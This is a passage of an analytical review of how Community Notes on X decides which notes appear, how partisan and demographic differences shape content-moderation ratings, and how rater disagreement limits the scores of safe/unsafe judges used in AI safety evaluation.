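| | Helpful votes, first side (88 raters) | Helpful votes, second side (12 raters) | Total share | Note intercept | Note factor |
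|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 88 | 0 | 88% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 66 | 9 | 75% | 0.45 | 0 |

Note A has an average rating of 1 on the first side and 0 on the second, so the formula requires 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. Note B averages 0.75 on both sides, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.45. (The penalties would change these values slightly.) Under the majority rule, only Note A passes 84%. The bridging rule requires an intercept of at least 0.40, so only Note B appears, even though fewer people liked it.

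The formula doesn't measure accuracy. A note gets a high intercept if it appeals to both sides, but not if it appeals to only one, whether or not it is true.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the rule change with the seven months after it. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people active in both periods. Independent evaluators also rated notes from the later period as more helpful, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference was not statistically significant. The bridging rule left more notes without a verdict than the majority rule, which Bertani and colleagues describe as trading coverage for broader agreement.

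### How few notes appear

Most Community Notes on X are never published. Chopra's *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (2025) describes an analysis of 1.76 million notes by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. The institute found that the share of English notes that were published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the Spanish share rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. About 6% of German notes (2,228 of 35,508) were displayed, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025), a comment by IDZ, a research institute in Jena.

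These rates understate how often a serious correction succeeds, because many notes aren't serious corrections. IDZ found that 55.5% of a sample of German notes contained opinions, mischief or arguments about other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti left out notes with fewer than five ratings, as X's procedure does, and counted only those that called a post misleading. Of these notes, 11.97% appeared, raters rejected 2.81%, and 85.22% never received a verdict.

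A note can lack a verdict because too few people rated it or because its raters disagreed. In small language communities, the main problem is a shortage of ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had displayed 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings per note raised the Greek figure to 11.68%.

Division matters more on political subjects. The table shows the share of notes that X displayed on four subjects, according to each team:

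| Subject | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti: US notes to March 2025 | Andreou and Sirivianos: all countries to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Elections, candidates and parties | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Israel and Gaza | 5.5% | 6.3% |

The teams used different keywords to sort the notes, so the columns are only roughly comparable. In both, a note about a scam is several times as likely to be published as one about an election. Poor quality doesn't fully explain why so few political notes are published. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, reviewed the 25 most-rated notes in a set about the 2024 US elections. They considered 11 accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

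Crowds in the experiment by Allen and colleagues did no worse on political articles than on others. Much of the contrast with bridging algorithms probably comes from how the ratings are combined. If Democrats rate an article 2 and Republicans rate it 6, averaging gives a score of 4, while a bridging algorithm displays nothing.

### Notes that disappear

X keeps recalculating a note's status as ratings come in, so a note can disappear after the public has seen it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. X later stopped displaying 13,202 of them (30.2%). Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by left-leaning authors.

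Displaying a note attracts more raters and more divided ones. The number of ratings rose by 39.3% as soon as a note was displayed. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more favourable, while people with opposing records became less favourable. These opponents cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. Yet when Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, estimated helpfulness rose more for notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed up. They conclude that polarised or strategic rating removes notes more than poor quality does. The rerun only partly supports this, because leaving out a bad note's critics would also raise its score.

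Some of the negative ratings come from organised campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a displayed note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar case in which an influencer claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured" weather event and urged followers to downvote the note correcting the claim. The note received a surge of negative ratings within an hour and then disappeared.

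Even without a campaign, a small group does most of the rating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters had cast about 80% of the 184 million ratings, and that the most active tenth was also the most politically polarised. They then reran X's published code without the most active raters. Removing just ten of roughly 1.3 million raters caused 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) to lose that status, which is a large effect for ten people. This doesn't show that the ten rated badly, because anyone who rates thousands of notes supplies a lot of the evidence the algorithm uses.

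### A second line of disagreement

The algorithm places everyone on a single line, but two people who vote the same way can still disagree about whether to believe a health agency. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two factors for each rater and note instead of one. On ratings the model had not seen, the second factor reduced the prediction error by 6%. A third reduced it by only another 0.3%.

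They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre, while notes about immigration, which divide left from right most strongly, lie near it. To check that the model had found more than a difference between topics, they estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine. Those positions still predicted how the same people rated notes on both subjects, and the second axis improved these predictions more than the first. The test establishes that a second kind of viewpoint carries over between topics, but that this viewpoint is trust in institutions remains an interpretation.

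X seldom displays notes that divide people along this second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly split left from right. X had displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the axis to X's model would not by itself get the divisive notes displayed, because their intercepts are low with or without it. It would show that people at one end of the axis find them helpful, whereas the present model treats them as having little appeal to anyone. Whether X should display such notes depends on what counts as broad agreement, which Andreou and Sirivianos leave open.

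### The Los Angeles ballot rumour

A post can lack a Community Note even when the evidence against it is clear, as an election rumour from June 2026 shows. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative candidate. One post received 4.6 million views. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automatic feed. The feed added votes for one group of candidates, then added votes for Pratt's group sixty seconds later, and someone took a screenshot in between. Over the two steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

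Anyone could check this against the county's published results. The US Attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration official, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of the notes, some written by AI systems, correctly said it was false, and many cited the official count. By June 10, X had displayed none of the 60. A tracking tool from Toronto Metropolitan University classified nearly all of the notes as deadlocked, so a shortage of ratings was not the reason. DiResta suggests that when one political side is motivated to believe a claim, its disagreement can block a basic correction. That fits how the algorithm works, although the data DiResta examined covered the notes and their status, not how each side had rated them.

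"No consensus" therefore describes the raters, and the evidence may still be very strong. When Community Notes are used as reference labels, a displayed note is fairly good evidence that a post is misleading, but a post without one should count as unlabelled. A developer who treated posts without notes as accurate would have added all 29 of these to the training data as examples of acceptable content.

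### The case for requiring agreement

The notes that do appear have a good record. De la Fuente and colleagues cite one study in which 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation were accurate. They also cite research showing that people across the political spectrum trust notes more than plain misinformation warnings, mainly because notes explain the context. Even some users whose own posts have received notes support the system.

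Professional fact-checks seem to help notes win agreement across parties. In the United States, 15.2% of notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data reached Helpful status, compared with 21.3% of those that cited a professional fact-check. For notes by right-leaning writers that cited one, the figure was 26.9%. Writers who use fact-checks may also be more careful in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that fact-checks can be useful in a politically mixed crowd despite conservatives' distrust of fact-checkers.

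Displayed notes are accurate partly because of how they are selected. Notes about scams and miracle cures meet the threshold for display easily, and they are also easier to get right than notes about an ongoing election dispute. High accuracy on vaccine notes is therefore weak evidence of how accurate political notes would be if X displayed more of them. Trust may depend on the same selection. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that confidence in the system could fall if notes appeared more often on controversial posts. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch more election rumours might therefore lose some of the cross-party trust that makes corrections persuasive.

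## Do people disagree about the facts or about the harm?

One X user may rate a Community Note as unhelpful because they believe the post it corrects. Another may know that the post is false but see no need for a correction. Their ratings look the same, and if a developer hired both as raters, both might label the post "safe".

### Holding the facts fixed

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tried to separate these two kinds of disagreement by telling people the facts. In the summer of 2021, they surveyed 1,120 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each participant saw two false political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. According to one headline, Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Each headline came with a statement that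 independent fact-checkers had established it was false.

| Share of headlines for which participants said ... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| the company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| they would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

The researchers distinguish three possible reasons for such differences. Partisans may believe different things (a "fact gap"), they may protect falsehoods that help their own side ("party promotion"), or they may want different amounts of false content removed, regardless of which side it helps (a "preference gap"). The preference gap was by far the largest. Republicans were equally willing to remove headlines that helped either party. Democrats were somewhat partisan, wanting to remove 75% of the headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped Democrats. Even the lower figure is almost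 twice the share that Republicans wanted to remove.

The design did not hold the facts completely fixed. Participants still rated 20% of the headlines as accurate, and members of both parties were more likely to believe the ones that suited them. Averaged over both kinds of headline, Democrats believed about 18% and Republicans about 27%. But if people had wanted to remove exactly the headlines they disbelieved, this difference would have produced a gap of only 9 percentage points, and the actual gap was 35. Appel and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only those participants who rated a headline as inaccurate, and Democrats were still nearly twice as likely to want it removed. (People who accept a fact-checker's verdict may differ from the rest of their party in other ways, so this comparison isn't perfect.)

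*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, a 2023 study by Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, supports this result. Partisan differences remained among people with accurate beliefs, such as those who rejected the claim that COVID-19 vaccines can cause infertility. Holocaust denial is the clearest case. Beliefs about it did not differ by party, but Appel and colleagues report a 30% partisan difference in support for removing it.

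These preferences can change. Appel and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lindner and Nosek in which Democrats cared more than Republicans about protecting free speech.

### Same order, different cutoffs

In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about hate speech. In December 2023, they asked 3,357 Americans to imagine they were in charge of a social media platform. Each participant read four descriptions of posts and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend or ban the account. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack (Black, Jewish, Palestinian or White people), the writer's party and position in society, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement.

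Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which posts most deserved removal. Both were more likely to remove attacks on Black or Jewish people than attacks on White people, and both removed more posts as the language became more severe. Neither treated writers from the other party more harshly. The main exception was that only Democrats prioritized removing attacks on Palestinians over attacks on White people. Participants expected less agreement than this. For instance, Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on Black people.

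However, Democrats removed a larger share of almost every kind of post, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points and by as much as 24.9 points for dehumanising posts. The two studies are compatible because Solomon and colleagues found agreement about the order in which to remove posts, while Appel and colleagues found disagreement about how many to remove.

Suppose two raters rank ten posts identically, from worst to mildest. One removes the worst seven and the other the worst three, which is close to the shares that Democrats and Republicans chose in the headline experiment. They give the same label to six posts: the three that both remove and the three that both keep. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the posts, so

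κ = (0.60 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.31

A developer who saw only this kappa might conclude that the two raters had quite different ideas of harm, even though they would rank the posts in the same order.

### Descriptions and real posts

Solomon and colleagues told participants which group a post attacked and how severe the language was. Raters who label real text have to judge both for themselves, so their politics can affect the order too.

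In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), conservative raters were more lenient on some kinds of posts and stricter on others. In the first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. More conservative participants gave lower racism ratings (a correlation of −0.44) to anti-Black posts, such as one asking why there is no white history month. But they found vulgar posts, such as a complaint about mosquito bites with a swear word in it, slightly more offensive (0.17). In the second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives gave posts in African American English higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism.

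People's specific attitudes predicted their ratings better than their general politics did. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). This relationship also appeared in the second study, where the one with conservatism was no longer significant.

Sap and colleagues then compared the raters with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. A detector may therefore reflect some raters' views more than others', but both correlations are weak and the difference between them is not quite statistically significant.

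A much larger dataset shows the opposite partisan difference from the headline experiment. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comment, the odds of asking for removal were about 25% lower for a liberal than for a conservative. This difference almost disappeared when the analysis also accounted for how toxic each person found the comment. So the conservatives in this sample seem to have asked for removal more often because they saw more toxicity, possibly in vulgar language. In the headline experiment, by contrast, people who agreed that a headline was false still disagreed about removing it. A developer can't correct for raters' politics with one fixed adjustment, because the direction of the difference depends on the content.

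### Who does the rating

Requests to remove comments vary by gender and race as well as politics. Chen and Lee estimate that, for the same comments, women would ask for removal 33% of the time and men 30%. They estimate 39% for Asian participants and 35% for Black participants, both higher than for White participants.

Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators with different demographic mixes to see how such differences affect moderation. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. They then measured how much this reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users had the smallest reductions even when the team matched the US population.

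The size of these effects is uncertain. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the person who decided on removal was often one of the few whose toxicity ratings counted for their group. That overlap would make groups look better protected by their own members even if every group had the same standards. Chen and Lee found a similar pattern when they used a model to estimate the missing decisions and let panels of five vote, which partly answers this objection.

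Professional raters also differ from ordinary ones. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After careless raters were excluded, 104 Americans remained who had each rated every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of "unsafe". In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them, including 30% where the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". An automated judge that matched the experts on every conversation would therefore agree with the crowd's majority on only 66% of them.

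About 14% of the conversations were on political topics, but Aroyo and colleagues recorded only the raters' gender, age and ethnicity. Their data therefore cannot show whether left-wing and right-wing raters judge chatbot safety differently.

### An election dataset with 34 annotators

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, recorded their annotators' politics. Their dataset, USE24-XD, contains 97,696 X posts from October 2024 to July 2025 that mention "election" and "2024". Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families judged whether each post fit each of five categories: conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Thirty-four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts using the same definitions, with three workers per post.

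The definitions mix factual questions with questions of judgment. "Speculation", for example, covers unverified claims that people circulate for political advantage, so an annotator has to assess both the evidence and the motive.

| Category | Two people: same answer | Two people: kappa | Two models: kappa | Posts flagged by people that models also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 82.9% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 81% |
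| Hate speech | 91.3% | 0.32 | 0.62 | 64% |
| Sensationalism | 68.3% | 0.23 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Speculation | 67.9% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Satire | 92.1% | 0.16 | 0.53 | 49% |

The last column compares a majority of three models with a majority of three people, averaged over different trios of models.

Wang and colleagues report agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.62 for people and 0.70 for models. The human figure greatly overstates how much people agreed, because it averages only the best of 193 sets of labels in each category. Each set covered just 25 posts, so some will show high agreement by luck. The overall human alphas for hate speech, sensationalism, speculation and satire were only 0.11 to 0.21. The models' 0.70 also comes from the best combinations, but luck matters much less there because there were only 20 possible trios of models and each had labelled the full dataset.

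The models were clearly more consistent with one another than the people were, and much cheaper. Labelling 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $9 with a model, compared with about $130 for one crowd worker. But consistency is not accuracy, since models can share the same mistakes. Measured against the human majority, a vote of three models reached an average kappa of 0.62 on conspiracy, 0.43 on hate speech and 0.31 on speculation. The best models caught 90% of the posts that people had called speculation, partly because models used that label so freely, on 33% to 59% of posts depending on the model. (All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

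About 60% of posts in the final dataset have at least one label, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that potentially harmful content is widespread. That figure is a poor estimate of harm, because a post can get a label just for containing a joke or an unsupported prediction.

The annotators' ideology had mostly small effects on which labels they used. People further to the right used "hate speech" somewhat more often and "speculation" slightly less. Ideology was most strongly associated with "speculation", which centrists used most. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, was 0.27 for "speculation" and 0.06 for "conspiracy".

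Even these modest results are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. The tests treat about 3,000 sets of answers as independent, but they came from 34 people who each labelled about 88 posts. If one person's answers resemble each other, the real amount of information is smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between answers from the same person. With m = 88 and an invented r of 0.1, the factor is 9.7, so the 3,000 answers are worth about 310 independent ones. Dividing the test statistics by 9.7 lowers the one for ideology and speculation from 222.5 to 22.9, still well above the 9.5 needed for significance. The one for ideology and conspiracy falls from 15.5 to 1.6, far below it.

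Thirty-four annotators are enough to show that people with identical instructions label the same election posts differently. Only three of the 34 were Republicans, which is too few to show how Republicans in general would label the posts, because one unusual person could change the result.

Party may also explain little of the disagreement between individuals. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a politically mixed group of annotators labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their party affected how they classified a comment's subject but had no significant effect on the more factual question of vaccination status. Even on the subject, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about as well as the whole group did (kappa was 0.51 for both).

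### What a written policy can settle

More evidence can settle for most people whether a headline is false. Participants in the experiment by Appel and colleagues rejected about four-fifths of the headlines. Evidence can also help with some questions about harm, such as whether false polling hours keep people from voting. But it can't determine how much of that harm a platform should tolerate for the sake of free speech.

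A written policy can settle this choice for raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 73.9% of posts (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20). A group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 72.5% (0.15). The group given detailed guidelines reached 93.7% (0.78). Annotators in that group could agree without changing their opinions about hate speech, because their task was to apply a rule instead of their own view. Röttger and colleagues caution that no guidelines cover every case and that annotators fall back on personal judgment in the gaps. Guidelines for contested election claims may have more gaps than guidelines for hate speech.

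When raters answer only factual questions and software applies the policy to their answers, the process can label more items as violations than raters would if they applied the policy themselves. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using four invented rules, which covered online comments, school meals, pets and clothing. Some participants said whether an item had certain features, while others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Any one of the features was enough to break the rule, so the two methods should have given the same results. But the factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgments did, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for comments and clothing. Models trained on the factual answers also flagged too many violations. Developers who want labels that follow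 a policy should therefore show raters the policy and ask whether the text violates it.

Even a detailed policy only determines which label is correct under that policy. A rater can correctly apply a rule against false headlines and still consider the rule censorship, as many Republicans in the headline experiment probably would. Written guidelines at least let people who object see the rule and challenge it, which they can't do when the standard is an unstated average of the raters' opinions.

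## What does human disagreement do to a safe/unsafe label?

Raters applying the same written policy still disagree about some contested claims, and a safe/unsafe label doesn't record that disagreement. If six raters in ten call a post unsafe, a judge that labels it safe gets no credit for agreeing with the other four. This limits the score that any judge can reach.

### The best possible score

Let p be the share of qualified raters who would call an item unsafe, where "qualified" just means that the developer accepts their judgment. A judge that labels the item unsafe agrees with a randomly drawn rater with probability p, and a judge that labels it safe agrees with probability 1 − p. The best a judge can do is the larger of the two, max(p, 1 − p), because mixing the labels at random only gives a result in between. Over n items, the highest possible agreement with a single rater is the average:

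ceiling = (1/n) × Σ max(p_i, 1 − p_i)

A judge reaches this ceiling by always giving the label that most raters would give. A more capable model can't exceed it, because the remaining errors come from disagreement among the raters.

The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, is 1 minus this ceiling. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it as the average of min(p, 1 − p). This estimate can be calculated from the shares alone, without a classifier.

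Two randomly drawn raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both choose "unsafe" or both choose "safe". This equals the ceiling when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and is lower otherwise. The gap is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when raters split three to one.

### A hundred claims

Suppose a test set has 100 claims. On the 60 clear ones, 95% of raters give the same label. On the other 40, which are contested, only 60% do.

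| | Clear claims (60) | Contested claims (40) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree with each other | 90.5% | 52.0% | 75.1% |
| Perfect majority-predicting judge agrees with one rater | 95.0% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| The same judge agrees with the majority of three raters | 99.3% | 64.8% | 85.5% |
| Judge that tosses a coin on contested claims agrees with one rater | 95.0% | 50.0% | 77.0% |

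The third row is higher than the second because the majority of three raters matches the larger side of opinion more often than a single rater does. On a contested claim, the probability of a match is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 with three raters, compared with 0.6 with one. The same judge would score 87.2% with five raters per claim and close to 100% with a very large panel. The score rises even though the judge and people's opinions stay the same, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many raters produced each reference label.

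The coin-tossing judge's 77% also exceeds the raters' 75.1% agreement with each other, even though it labels the contested claims at random. Exceeding human agreement is therefore a low bar. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) makes this point more generally, using simulations in which a model agreed with an annotator more than two annotators agreed with each other.

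This happens with real raters too. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study unrelated to safety, four people and an automated judge scored 168 images. Pairs of people gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average, while the judge matched the consensus of all four 67.9% of the time. Most of that gap arises because a consensus is easier to match than one person's score. Against one person at a time, the judge's kappa averaged about 0.56, compared with 0.53 between two people. The paper reasonably concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth human would not make the measurement more reliable, but these figures can establish only reliability.

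*Venire* (2024) describes a system for sending difficult moderation decisions to a panel, and its figures are very similar to the invented ones. Its model correctly predicted 82% of individual toxicity ratings and 86% of the majority labels from five raters. But only 29% of the ratings and 21% of the majority labels were "toxic", so labelling every comment "not toxic" would have matched 71% of the ratings and 79% of the majority labels.

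### Agreement and truth

Some contested claims have a correct answer regardless of what raters think. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) warns that the distance between combined human labels and the truth is usually unknown. It examines when a classifier's accuracy against those labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy.

When a judge is tested against human labels, its score depends a good deal on whether it makes the same mistakes as the raters. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time and the judge 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the judge matches the labels on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of items, so the test understates its accuracy. A second judge that had learned to copy the raters' errors would match every label and rank above the first, despite being right only 90% of the time. Shared errors are especially likely with a political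 rumour that many people believe.

Agreement between judges also calls for caution, since judges can agree on most samples and still make mistakes. When Anthropic tested chatbots for political even-handedness, two of its Claude models, acting as graders, agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% and 94% of samples. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Yet Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the user's request.

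Where no fact can settle the question, the score depends on who the raters are. Suppose the 40 contested claims divide people strictly by party, and 60% of the raters belong to one party. A judge reaches the 81% ceiling by taking that party's side on all 40. With the proportions of raters reversed, the same labels would score 73%. *Jury Learning* (2022) addresses this problem by modelling annotators individually, so that a developer has to state whose views should decide a disputed item, though it doesn't tell the developer whose views to choose.

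### What an average hides

Across all 100 claims, the best possible judge scores only four percentage points higher than the one that tosses coins. A developer comparing overall scores could easily mistake the difference for noise, or for a slight weakness on every kind of claim.

An older dataset has the same problem. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which crowd workers labeled about 24,000 tweets, with a reported agreement score of 92%. A majority of workers called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the workers agreed unanimously on that label for only 1.3%, roughly a quarter of the tweets that received it. Much of the 92% presumably came from tweets that hardly anyone found hateful.

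*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting patterns of disagreement and confidence intervals along with the main agreement figure. For contested claims, the most useful addition would be a separate score for items on which raters split.

A developer needs a fair number of raters to find those items. If people split 60/40 on a contested claim, three raters will still be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the claim will look clear. Small panels also make the ceiling look too high. In this example, estimating it from the observed split among three raters per claim would give almost 88%, when the true figure is 81%.

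Annotators sometimes disagree only because they misread a question or answer the same question differently on different days. Gordon and colleagues tried to remove this noise by using questions that annotators had answered more than once to estimate how often a person departs from their own usual answer. They then compared a classifier with individual annotators' usual answers, using ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one (0.5 is chance). On a popular toxicity task, models had reached 0.95 against the combined labels. After the correction, even an imaginary classifier that predicted every combined label perfectly scored only 0.73. Scores for object recognition hardly changed, which suggests that the toxicity result reflects real differences of opinion rather than a side effect of the method.

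### What a cut-off does

A safe/unsafe label usually comes from applying a cut-off to a finer measure, such as a probability from the judge, a severity score or a count of votes.

Suppose two raters score texts for harm from 0 to 100, and one always gives five points more than the other. They never give the same score, but with a cut-off at 50, their labels differ only on texts that the milder rater scores from 45 to 49. If 3 texts in 100 are in that range, the raters agree on 97%, but if 40 are, they agree on only 60%. The cut-off turns each of those small differences into a pair of opposite labels, which was also Poynter's objection to Lim's count of contradictory fact-checks. A cut-off therefore raises percent agreement on a test set of obvious cases and lowers it on a set of borderline ones, which contested claims often are.

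Moving the cut-off also changes the harm rate. Return to the 100 claims, and suppose that 55 of the clear ones are safe and 5 unsafe, and that 40% of raters would call each contested claim unsafe. Three raters label every claim, and the developer chooses how many votes make it unsafe:

| Rule | Expected harm rate |
|---|---|
| At least one rater of three | 44% |
| At least two of three | 19% |
| All three | 7% |

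The texts and the raters' opinions are the same in each row. Most of the change comes from the contested claims, which account for about 31 of the 44 flags under the first rule and fewer than 3 of the 7 under the last.

In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants rated 53% of a set of comments "not toxic", 39% "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic. The share of toxic comments is therefore 47% if "slightly toxic" counts as toxic, but 8% if only "very" and "extremely" toxic do. Participants disagreed to some extent about 85% of the comments, so a different group could have given most of them a different label.

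Moving the cut-off can even reverse a comparison. Imagine that 10% of one chatbot's answers are mildly harmful and 1% are seriously harmful, while the figures for another are 4% and 3%. A strict cut-off that counts both kinds gives the first chatbot the worse harm rate, 11% against 7%. A lenient one that counts only serious harm gives it the better rate, 1% against 3%. Even if a benchmark applies one cut-off to every system, its ranking still depends on where that cut-off is. (Correcting a harm rate for a judge's errors, a later subject, doesn't remove this dependence, because the correction has to assume one definition of harm.)

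Someone has to choose the cut-off for a model's probability, just as someone has to choose a rule about votes, though the cut-off can look more objective. Anthropic's graders gave probabilities, while GPT-5 gave only finished answers. To make the two comparable, Anthropic kept a cut-off of 0.5 for most of its measures and lowered it to 0.1 for one, on whether a response acknowledged opposing perspectives. A probability of 0.2 is therefore above the cut-off on that measure and below it on the others. This was a reasonable way to compare the two graders, but it can't show that either drew the line in the right place.

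### When a second set of raters labels the data

If many items are close to the cut-off, a second round of labelling should change a good share of the labels. Two recent studies of safety datasets found that it does.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models from the GPT and Qwen families label chatbot responses from BeaverTails, a widely used collection of prompts and responses with safe/unsafe labels. Any two of the models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items. The researchers add that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset. That is a guess about human disagreement based on disagreement between models, and it comes from a single category, drugs and weapons. The experiment did not cover political claims, so the figure can't be applied to them.

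In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, without seeing the original labels. Their two-way label differed from the original on 27.5% of the prompts. The researchers deliberately picked difficult prompts, which a set of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so this figure is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole. About 70% of the prompts were adversarial, meaning that the writer had disguised the request, for example as fiction.

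The students judged 15.2% of all the prompts harmful where the original label was "safe", and 12.3% safe where it was "harmful". The harm rate rose by only 2.9 percentage points, although more than a quarter of the labels changed. Two sets of labels can therefore have nearly the same harm rate but differ on which texts are harmful.

Some of the new labels are probably corrections. Relabelling from "safe" to "harmful" was much more common for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for others (7.0%), and Ferrao and colleagues suggest that disguised requests mislead automated labellers more than they mislead people. A classifier trained with the students' labels did slightly better on other safety tests than one trained with the originals, with an average F1 of 0.811 compared with 0.800. But the students often disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.55.

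The students had chosen from four levels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful and completely harmful. Ferrao and colleagues justify merging these into two by arguing that most disagreements were between neighbouring levels and did not cross the line between safe and harmful. This is only partly convincing, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours on opposite sides of that line. If the students used "safe" and "harmful" about equally often, a kappa of 0.55 means that roughly 22% of pairs did cross it.

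The right response to a changed label depends on why it changed. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish rater mistakes, unclear policy wording, and differences in values. They found likely examples of each in chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues collected. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a response the policy neither allowed nor prohibited. Ratings also differed by age and education for some replies to false claims, such as a friendly change of subject after a user argued that the Earth is flat.

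Better instructions can remove mistakes, and clearer rules can reduce ambiguity. Both move p towards 0 or 1 and raise the highest score a judge can reach. Differences in values can persist, although a specific rule may still lead people with different values to the same label. A majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement alike.

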